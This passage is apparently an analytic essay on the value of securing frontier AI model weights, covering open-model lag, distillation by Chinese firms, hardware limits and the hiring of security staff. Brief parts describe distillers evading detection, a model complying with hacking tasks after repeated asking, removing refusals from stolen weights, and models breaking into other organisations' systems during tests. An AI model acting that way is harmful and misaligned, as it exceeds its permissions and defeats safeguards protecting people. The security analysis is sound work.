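Raschka's figures are low partly because they measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. Epoch's daily average is more relevant here because thieves would compare a stolen model with whatever they could download that day.

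### A four-month example

Suppose open models match every frontier model four months after its release. A thief who steals a model on release day has a four-month head start before everyone else can download an equally capable one. A theft three months later gives a one-month head start, and a theft after four months gives almost nothing. If each month is worth the same to the thief, a three-month delay removes three quarters of the theft's value.

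A company can't choose when a theft will succeed, but it can make success less likely in any given month. The table uses the monthly chances from the earlier example, 25 per cent with weak security and 5 per cent with better security. A theft that comes too late counts as a head start of zero. For simplicity, thefts happen at the end of a month.

| Open models catch up after | Average head start at 25% a month | Average head start at 5% a month |
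| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 0.3 months | Less than 0.1 months |
| 4 months | 1.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 8 months | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |

With a four-month lag, better security cuts the thief's average head start by about three quarters, but that is only one month. With an eight-month lag it cuts the head start by about three months, and with a two-month lag there is almost no head start to cut. The objection that security is pointless is therefore much stronger if Raschka's lowest figures are right than if CAISI's figure is.

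The example starts counting on release day, but a thief can steal a model as soon as the developer has trained it. The thief also needs time to get the stolen copy working. Counting from the end of training:

head start = months before release + open-weight lag − months until the theft − months to set up

If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and open-weight models lag four months behind the sale, a free equivalent arrives seven months after internal use begins. A thief who needs four of those months to steal the model and one to set it up still gets a two-month head start, even though the theft was delayed by as long as the open-weight lag. If the developer never releases the model, a free equivalent may take much longer to arrive, and outsiders can't measure how long. Epoch's researchers warn that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable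 models, so their four-month estimate may understate the gap.

### What the average hides

An open model can match a frontier model's average score without matching the ability a thief wants. For example, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was the best open model at hacking when two government institutes tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

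On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot released this open model in July, about three months after Anthropic announced the first model to finish that network. The institutes also asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models managed to run code of their own choosing on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 never did, so it is unknown how many months behind it was on this test. The results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but someone who wanted to build browser attacks in August 2026 would still have gained a lot from stealing an American model.

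Nobody knows whether the lag will grow or shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection seems doubtful, because open developers learn partly from closed models and can't learn from models that don't exist yet. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

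There are also reasons to expect a longer lag. The research firm RedMonk found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. RedMonk says that nearly all of the largest and best open models of 2026 come from China. If the few companies that make them stopped publishing weights, a lag of four months could become a year or more, and a stolen model would stay valuable for that long.

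### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

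They also describe how the companies avoid detection. Developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk and send requests through middlemen, called "transfer stations", that hide the requests' country of origin. If a provider blocks one path, software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers in case the provider is deliberately degrading them.

Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee of 28.8 million queries made through nearly 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 per account. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, or some 60 GB at two bytes each. That is about 6 per cent the size of a 1 TB model, and an egress limit has to allow all of it.

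Distillation copies the abilities that a company's questions draw out of a rival's model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists coding, mathematics, legal work, customer service and tool use among the abilities the Chinese companies sought. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step. A company still needs a decent model to train and chips to train it on. The agencies behind the warning dispute DeepSeek's claim that a model cost it only $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the value of the distilled data.

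Distillation should work worst for abilities that a developer blocks. If Claude refuses to write an attack on a browser, a rival has no answer to train on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building attacks. This is plausible, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, while a company distilling the public versions would have met many refusals. But nobody has tested the explanation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. A thief with the weights can remove the refusals, so the difference between stealing a model and distilling it is probably greatest for the abilities that would do the most harm.

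Distillation also requires access to the model, so a rival can't distil one that a developer uses only internally. The weights of such a model therefore deserve more protection than those of a model the developer sells access to.

The agencies suggest that providers vary their answers, show less of a model's reasoning, or quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. These measures would annoy honest customers who were wrongly suspected. If they worked, they might also make weight theft more attractive. Several of the accused companies publish the leading open-weight models, so less distillation would probably leave those models further behind the frontier and give a thief a longer head start. A state that already had the weights could use them to produce as many training examples as it liked, without refusals, and pass those to its companies. Developers who get better at blocking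 fake accounts should therefore expect more attempts to steal the weights.

### Copying the ideas behind it

Brundage gives up on keeping most research ideas secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND are a little more hopeful, calling the problem hard but "not intractable". They identify 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights and define five levels of protection to match the five classes of attacker.

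The two lowest levels require ordinary good practice, much of which most developers may already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats, and divisions within the company's network. The top two add shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations, possibly with government help. The main principle at every level is to divide up information so that few people know a whole technique, which interferes with research more than guarding a file does.

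The experts RAND consulted thought that even the weakest attackers had a good chance of exploiting human mistakes, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. Egress limits don't help against such mistakes. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. But the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model, so a company that wants to protect its ideas also has to protect its weights.

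According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that needed $1 billion of computing would take about $350 million of computing a year later and $125 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The rate is an average for the whole field, including published ideas, and may have changed since 2023.

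If a rival stole techniques that put it eight months ahead of where it would otherwise be, it would be like doubling its supply of training chips. The benefit would last until the rival would have discovered the techniques anyway. A state with many chips but weaker methods could gain more from stealing techniques than from stealing weights. But it would still have to spend months training a model, so stolen techniques are a poor substitute for stolen weights if the state wants a particular model now.

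### How much a thief can run

Having the weights doesn't help much without enough chips. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model, take up about 1.56 TB. Tom's Hardware reports that one set-up listed by Mozilla for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. However, the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, say eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips are enough for light use. According to Mozilla's report, most people who have the model can't run it. A stolen frontier model of similar size would need similar hardware.

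This matters most to a state that wants the model to do the work of a large research staff. If the state has a tenth as many suitable chips as the developer, it can get roughly a tenth as much work out of the same model. Over a four-month head start, it would get as much work as the developer gets in about 12 days. Restricting a rival's chip supply therefore makes any model it steals less valuable, and delaying the theft reduces that value further.

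A shortage of chips does much less to prevent uses that need only a few copies of the model. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so a state with few chips could still afford a great many such attacks. A small group might rent chips. If each chip cost $5 an hour, the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 attacker would pay for eight chips for about ten days. That could be enough for someone who wants instructions rather than a research programme.

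People with less hardware have to use smaller models. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. The open models that someone with one chip can run are therefore much more than four months behind. But a stolen model would be just as hard for that person to run, so the hardware limit protects the public from both open and stolen models.

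### A rival state and a terrorist group

A state trying to catch up with a rival cares how its best model compares with the rival's, and it can use any route to close the gap. If distillation, borrowed ideas and open models would leave it only four months behind without theft, stealing a model already on sale can gain it four months at most. Whether preventing that is worth a large sacrifice depends on how fast AI is improving. Four months could decide who stays ahead at the pace Karnofsky expects once models do research as well as people, but it would be a modest commercial advantage at an ordinary pace.

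Delaying a state's theft is worth most when the target is an unreleased model that automates research. The state can't distil that model or download an equally capable one, and with enough chips it could use a stolen copy to catch up in everything else. The four-month figure is of little use for estimating the value of delay in this case.

A terrorist group might want only one ability, such as help with making a pathogen, from a model that won't refuse, so it doesn't need to match the frontier. It probably can't distil a model or train one from stolen ideas, because both take chips and expertise. It would have to get a stolen copy or wait for someone to publish a good enough model. Until someone does, preventing theft could keep the group from getting that ability. Afterwards, protecting the original model does almost nothing to stop the group, however far ahead the frontier has moved.

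Safeguards in the published model won't help much. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

The value of a few months' delay therefore depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, though they are already losing some of that time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defences against a pandemic take much longer. A country cannot develop new vaccines and stockpile enough protective equipment for its whole population in four months, so a government that fears a biological attack needs the dangerous capability to stay out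 of attackers' reach for years.

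## Whether enough security staff can be hired, and whether their motives matter

Protecting a dangerous model from attackers for years takes security staff as well as equipment. Some observers think developers can hire enough of them, because computer security is an established trade and AI companies can pay well. Others say that demand for good security staff far exceeds supply, and point out that few took the job mainly to prevent global disasters. Staff who work for pay, prestige or interest in the job might defend a model against the wrong people.

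### A search that failed

Much of the pessimism about hiring goes back to one unsuccessful search. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It wanted someone who could judge which measures were feasible, help put them in place and build up the field. More than a year later it had hired nobody, according to *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), by Zabel and Muehlhauser, two of its staff. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.

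Senior security people kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a seller's market. The best candidates could run large teams working on interesting systems, for salaries of six or seven figures. The job at Open Philanthropy combined duties from several ordinary roles, served small organisations with very different needs, and would have brought little prestige within the profession. Zabel and Muehlhauser also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and they were wary of giving a newcomer sensitive information. They worried, too, that grantees would feel obliged to work with anyone their funder sent.

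Most of these problems don't affect a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are well known, have large teams, and employ people who know how to interview a security engineer. They still face the seller's market and the caution about sensitive information, but the failed search is much better evidence about small nonprofits than about the companies that hold the weights.

One commenter on the post had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter thought someone who could encrypt a company's cloud servers was probably available, perhaps for $200 an hour or more. The authors replied that they needed something closer to a security officer, who could build new threat models, meaning accounts of who might attack, what they want and how they might get it. They had tried a few consultants without success, and had struggled to find experienced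 people who readily adapted standard thinking to unusual threats. The two sides largely agreed that people can be hired for ordinary security work, but the authors were trying to fill a different job.

In a 2023 conversation published by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had never seen a "hiring nightmare" like Open Philanthropy's search for security staff. When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that all the good people already had exciting, well-paid jobs in which they barely had to work. Wiblin thought that 10 or 15 years earlier it might have been reasonable to expect companies to recruit from the mainstream. He said that expectation had turned out to be wrong, but he didn't know why.

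In an older interview in the same compilation, the security specialist Bruce Schneier said that hiring such people was "certainly" practical. He cited Google, which had strengthened its defences after Chinese hackers and the NSA each got in, and which he thought was probably secure against most state attacks. Google shows what a rich company can do with several years and a lot of staff, but "most" state attacks may not include the top-priority operation that SL5 is meant to stop.

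Schneier also described a severe shortage, with hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs in the United States alone. That figure is old and covers jobs at every level, many of which companies filled by training people on the job. It is weak evidence about whether ten AI developers can each find 20 people who have defended a network against a foreign intelligence service.

### Whom developers have hired, and for how much

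Karnofsky accepted that AI might one day become so important that developers could hire the best security staff, but in 2023 he thought they were nowhere near that point. Developers have since hired some very senior people. Jason Clinton came to Anthropic from Google to lead its security team, and the company later hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix as chief information security officer, with Clinton as his deputy, according to The Stack. OpenAI hired its security chief from the data analysis company Palantir (SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*).

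OpenAI and Anthropic also recruit from American intelligence. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, which draws partly on the Financial Times. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees.

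Pay is high but not extraordinary for the industry. *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement Anthropic ran in June, offered $320,000 a year. On the job board that carried it, the 112 security engineering jobs with disclosed pay have a median of $210,000 and a maximum of $405,000. Company shares can add a lot to this pay.

A developer could easily afford a large team at these rates. Two hundred engineers at $320,000 would cost $64 million a year, or $128 million if shares and overheads doubled the expense. That is less than 1 per cent of the tens of billions of dollars a leading developer may spend on chips. Ladish guesses that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget, but salaries can't make up most of that.

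Higher pay mostly moves experienced people from one employer to another. An AI company can use it to hire someone from a bank or a cloud provider within months, but training a replacement takes years. If AI companies recruit heavily from cloud providers and chip makers, they may weaken the suppliers their security depends on.

Job advertisements give some sign of continuing demand for security staff. Anthropic first advertised for a more senior engineer in February 2026 and was still updating the advertisement in August (*Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, 2026). In September, Anthropic (2026) was also advertising a job on the team that designs the cryptography protecting its model weights. These advertisements don't prove that the company couldn't find anyone, because a growing company may leave one up to hire several people.

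No frontier developer seems to publish the current size of its security team. Jeffrey Ladish said that he was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team in 2022, that the team had grown to a few dozen by February 2024, and that the company planned to double it soon. A guide for job candidates, which may not be official, describes nine security engineering teams at Anthropic. If each had five to 15 people, they would total 45 to 135. An advertisement for Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk* mentions a team of four to six engineers, and OpenAI describes its detection and response staff as "several small teams of senior engineers". By comparison, the most capable type of attacker RAND considers can put 1,000 people on a single operation.

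### Were the 2019 forecasts right?

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated the 2019 demand for security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk at about 3 to 15 people. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75.

Whether these forecasts have already come true depends on which jobs count. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours had 91 security jobs on its job board, which lists work it considers valuable for the world. If they all count, demand passed 75 in less than six years. But many of those employers would presumably have accepted someone with no special interest in catastrophes. Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 full-time staff working on AI infrastructure security is closer to what the forecasts were about, although it leaves out unfilled jobs. By that measure, demand has passed 25 but perhaps not 75. Either way,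 Zabel and Muehlhauser were right that demand would grow several times over.

They were less accurate about who would fill the jobs. They expected a continuing shortage of people focused on catastrophic risk and hoped such people would train in security. The most visible hires since then have been career professionals from technology companies and intelligence agencies.

The field is still short of people in every area, according to *AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours. The review finds the greatest need for people who work on infrastructure security, hardware, or methods of verifying that AI developers keep to agreements, and for people who understand both security and modern machine learning in depth. It also finds far more junior than senior people in the field. 80,000 Hours encourages people to take up these careers, so it has some reason to emphasise the need, and it doesn't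 give figures for unfilled jobs.

Its advice is still closer to Schneier's view than to Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 view. It tells experienced security professionals to apply immediately, because they can learn what they need about AI much more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It mentions a focus on catastrophic risk only as one of "a few other things that help".

### Borrowing engineers

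A developer can also move existing staff to security. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because its model Mythos had become an attractive target. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

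If the engineers spent an average of three months on this, they contributed about 37 years of work, roughly what a team of three dozen would do in a year. Anthropic says the effort reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must authenticate before they communicate. Nobody outside the company has published a test of these changes, but they are the right kind for making weights harder to steal.

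This is probably the best evidence that a company can find security workers quickly if it is willing to delay other things. It also partly supports Karnofsky's warning that a company can't "bolt" security onto its existing systems overnight. Anthropic had to retire old infrastructure and restrict access it had previously allowed. Doing this earlier might have taken fewer engineers.

AI creates more work for security staff and does some of it. Clinton says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's software engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Even if the security team had grown as fast as the rest of engineering, each member would have about eight times as much code to protect. People couldn't review it all at the old pace, so Claude, which writes most of the code, now also does much of the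 reviewing. This reduces the need for reviewers more than the need for people who can decide what reviewers should look for.

### Work that others can check

For much of this work, an engineer's motives should make very little difference. Installing a security update, removing an old password or cutting the number of accounts that can read the weights doesn't require a view about the future of AI, and a colleague or an automatic test can check whether each task was done. How well it is done probably depends more on how careful the engineer is than on whether they mainly want a promotion or fear human extinction.

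Anthropic's 150 engineers are some evidence for this, since the company moved them from product work rather than recruiting them as security specialists. But people who choose to work at Anthropic may worry about AI more than most engineers do, which weakens the evidence. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are a better example, since nothing suggests that their success depended on fear of a catastrophe.

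Motives matter more where nobody can easily check the result. If a security chief decides not to plan for an attack by a foreign state, the company may see nothing wrong for years.

### Which attackers the staff plan for

Bloomfield argued in a 2023 career review that standard security advice is aimed at profit and regulatory compliance, so someone who understands an organisation's mission can protect it better. A reader found this surprising and asked why organisations couldn't just hire professionals and explain what they were worried about.

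The reply described two cases. In one, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to prevent a breach that might stop it from achieving them. The contractors wrote policies designed to reassure customers and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The company had explained its aims clearly, but the contractors may not have believed it, because so many companies claim to put their mission before money. In the other case, the security chief of a large technology company suggested that AI developers buy insurance against a breach. When told that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen model on its own citizens, the security chief agreed, but remarked that nobody could sue the developer over that.

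An invented example shows how this habit of thought could change a company's priorities.

| | Ransomware attack | State steals the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance this year | 10% | 2% |
| Loss to the company if it happens | $200 million | $500 million |
| Loss to everyone else if it happens | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Average loss to the company | $20 million | $10 million |
| Average loss to everyone, company included | $25 million | $410 million |

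Two equally skilled security chiefs who agree on all the probabilities could still set different priorities. One who counts only the company's losses will deal with ransomware first, while one who counts everyone's losses will put model theft first by a wide margin.

However, the company can tell its security chief to count the $20 billion, even if the chief doesn't privately care about it. The contractors show that instructions may not be enough, but a developer can give far more detailed ones than a small client usually does. It can specify RAND's attacker classes, for instance, and pay testers to imitate them. Two anecdotes also can't show how often professionals misunderstand, or whether people with the right motives make fewer mistakes.

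The experience of people from intelligence agencies is another reason to doubt that security staff need to be motivated by catastrophic risk. Someone who spent 20 years hunting foreign spies doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to expect China to steal a valuable model. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought people focused on catastrophic risk might pay more attention to resisting attacks by states. That may have been an advantage in 2019, when many companies didn't try to resist such attacks, but a former counterintelligence officer now offers the same advantage and has much more experience.

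Such an officer may be slower to notice threats that don't resemble espionage, such as a terrorist group that wants only one dangerous ability or a model that tries to escape. But people who worry about these threats can overlook them too. Anthropic, where many staff take catastrophic risk seriously, admits that its work in the spring missed the security of tests run by outside evaluators. Its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of this kind.

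Some security professionals are motivated by something other than money or worry about catastrophic risk. One, who writes the security newsletter tl;dr sec, explained a move to OpenAI as a chance to "meaningfully raise the world's security bar". A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post knew many security people who rejected the usual arguments about catastrophic risk but feared that surveillance could help create a lasting totalitarian state. Such people might care strongly about keeping a powerful model from a dictatorship. The same commenter suspected that security is harder to learn than machine learning, and suggested persuading experienced security people to take catastrophic risk more seriously.

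### Telling the company to slow down

Security staff sometimes have to recommend a measure that delays a product or makes researchers less productive. Someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe has a stronger reason to insist on such a measure than someone who hopes for a bonus when the product succeeds. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's principles. This principle is sensible, since researchers tend to get around rules that make their work impossible, but it could also make a cautious employee reluctant to object.

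Conviction can also weaken security. An employee who believes the world will be safer if their own company builds the most powerful AI first may think that losing three months of its lead to a strict security measure is more dangerous than the risk of theft. An employee without that belief might find it easier to report that the weights aren't safe.

Security staff also need the authority to stop a project. Anthropic's security team could direct the work in the spring only because the company let that work displace research and product development. A security chief who can block a release and reports to the board needs less courage to say no than one who has to persuade every product manager.

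Security engineers are in high demand, so whatever their motives, those with other job offers risk less by objecting to management's decisions. Karnofsky similarly argued that people in such demand are more likely to have influence and credibility. There is no systematic evidence that motivated staff object more often, or that managers listen to them more.

### Who stays and who leaves

Security teams lose knowledge whenever someone leaves, and every new member is another person to vet. If 20 per cent of a team leaves each year, only about half of the original members will remain after three years. If 10 per cent leaves, nearly three quarters will. The SL5 Task Force expected it to take roughly three years to make SL5 available, so turnover could matter a lot to a developer trying to reach it.

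Zabel and Muehlhauser expected security work on catastrophic risks to appeal more to people who care about those risks. If they are right, other employers should find it harder to tempt such people away. But people who care about a cause can still leave an employer, as Ladish did when he left Anthropic's security team but kept working on the risks of AI. People with strong views may also resign if they think their company is behaving recklessly. Shares that take years to vest give all employees a reason to stay, whatever their motives. Nobody appears to have compared whether employees who care about these risks stay longer than those who don't.

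### Bribery and loyalty

A person who fears a catastrophe would plausibly be less willing to sell a model's weights. But a foreign spy service can recruit people without money, by appealing to their political views, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, or by claiming to be slowing AI down. Strong convictions may protect a developer against bribes but make it more vulnerable to such appeals.

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder hidden at the company, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI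 engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors also say the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country.

These are allegations, and they don't establish whether the engineer acted for money, out of loyalty or under pressure. So we can't tell from this case whether a company that hired people for their belief in the work would have been safer. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs, and that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Belief in the work is little help to an employee if a foreign government is threatening their family.

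Limiting access would probably reduce the risk of a leak more than choosing employees by their motives. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is about 64 per cent. If better motives halved each person's chance of leaking, this would fall to about 40 per cent. If the company instead let only ten of the same employees read the weights, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

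### When conviction is mistaken for skill

A company that hires only security staff motivated by catastrophic risk has fewer people to choose from. Suppose 500 qualified people would take a security job at an AI developer, 20 of them have this motivation, and the motivation is unrelated to skill. On average, the best of the 20 will rank about 24th among the 500, and the tenth best will rank about 239th. A company could therefore fill one senior post this way without giving up much skill, but a whole team hired this way would be much less skilled than one chosen from all 500.

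In the discussion of Bloomfield's review, one reader suggested that if professionals' main failing was not understanding what an organisation cared about, a small consultancy could brief and supervise them. Another preferred to make one person inside each organisation responsible for its security, with the power to make decisions. A developer could combine the two ideas by having a few people who deeply understand the danger set the threat model and check the results, while ordinary professionals do most of the work.

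Even those few people would be hard to find. One participant noted that people who can both explain security to a chief executive and design sensible policies tend to be senior, while people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about catastrophic risk is common, tend to be early or mid-career. Hiring a young person who shares that concern to run security might therefore be worse than hiring an experienced professional and spending several weeks explaining the risk.

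### When conviction is mistaken for loyalty

An interviewer can test whether applicants write secure code much more easily than whether they sincerely fear a catastrophe. Any applicant can read the published essays and repeat their arguments, and a trained spy would prepare more carefully than an honest applicant.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a spy, and that 90 per cent of spies pass an interview about motives, because they have rehearsed, but only 60 per cent of honest applicants do. About 1.5 in 1,000 of those who pass are then spies, so the interview has made the company slightly less safe. The risk grows if managers trust people more for having passed. The candidate guide to Anthropic's security teams lists tests of coding and system design, discussions of past work and reference checks, but no separate test of motives, which seems wise.

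The danger of hiring a spy may be greatest among people who already know each other. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as a small, close-knit field in which many organisations write papers together or share offices, and word about good people spreads quickly. This helps employers find talent when candidates are scarce. It also means that a spy who wins the trust of one organisation might get introductions to several others from people who believe they are recommending a friend.
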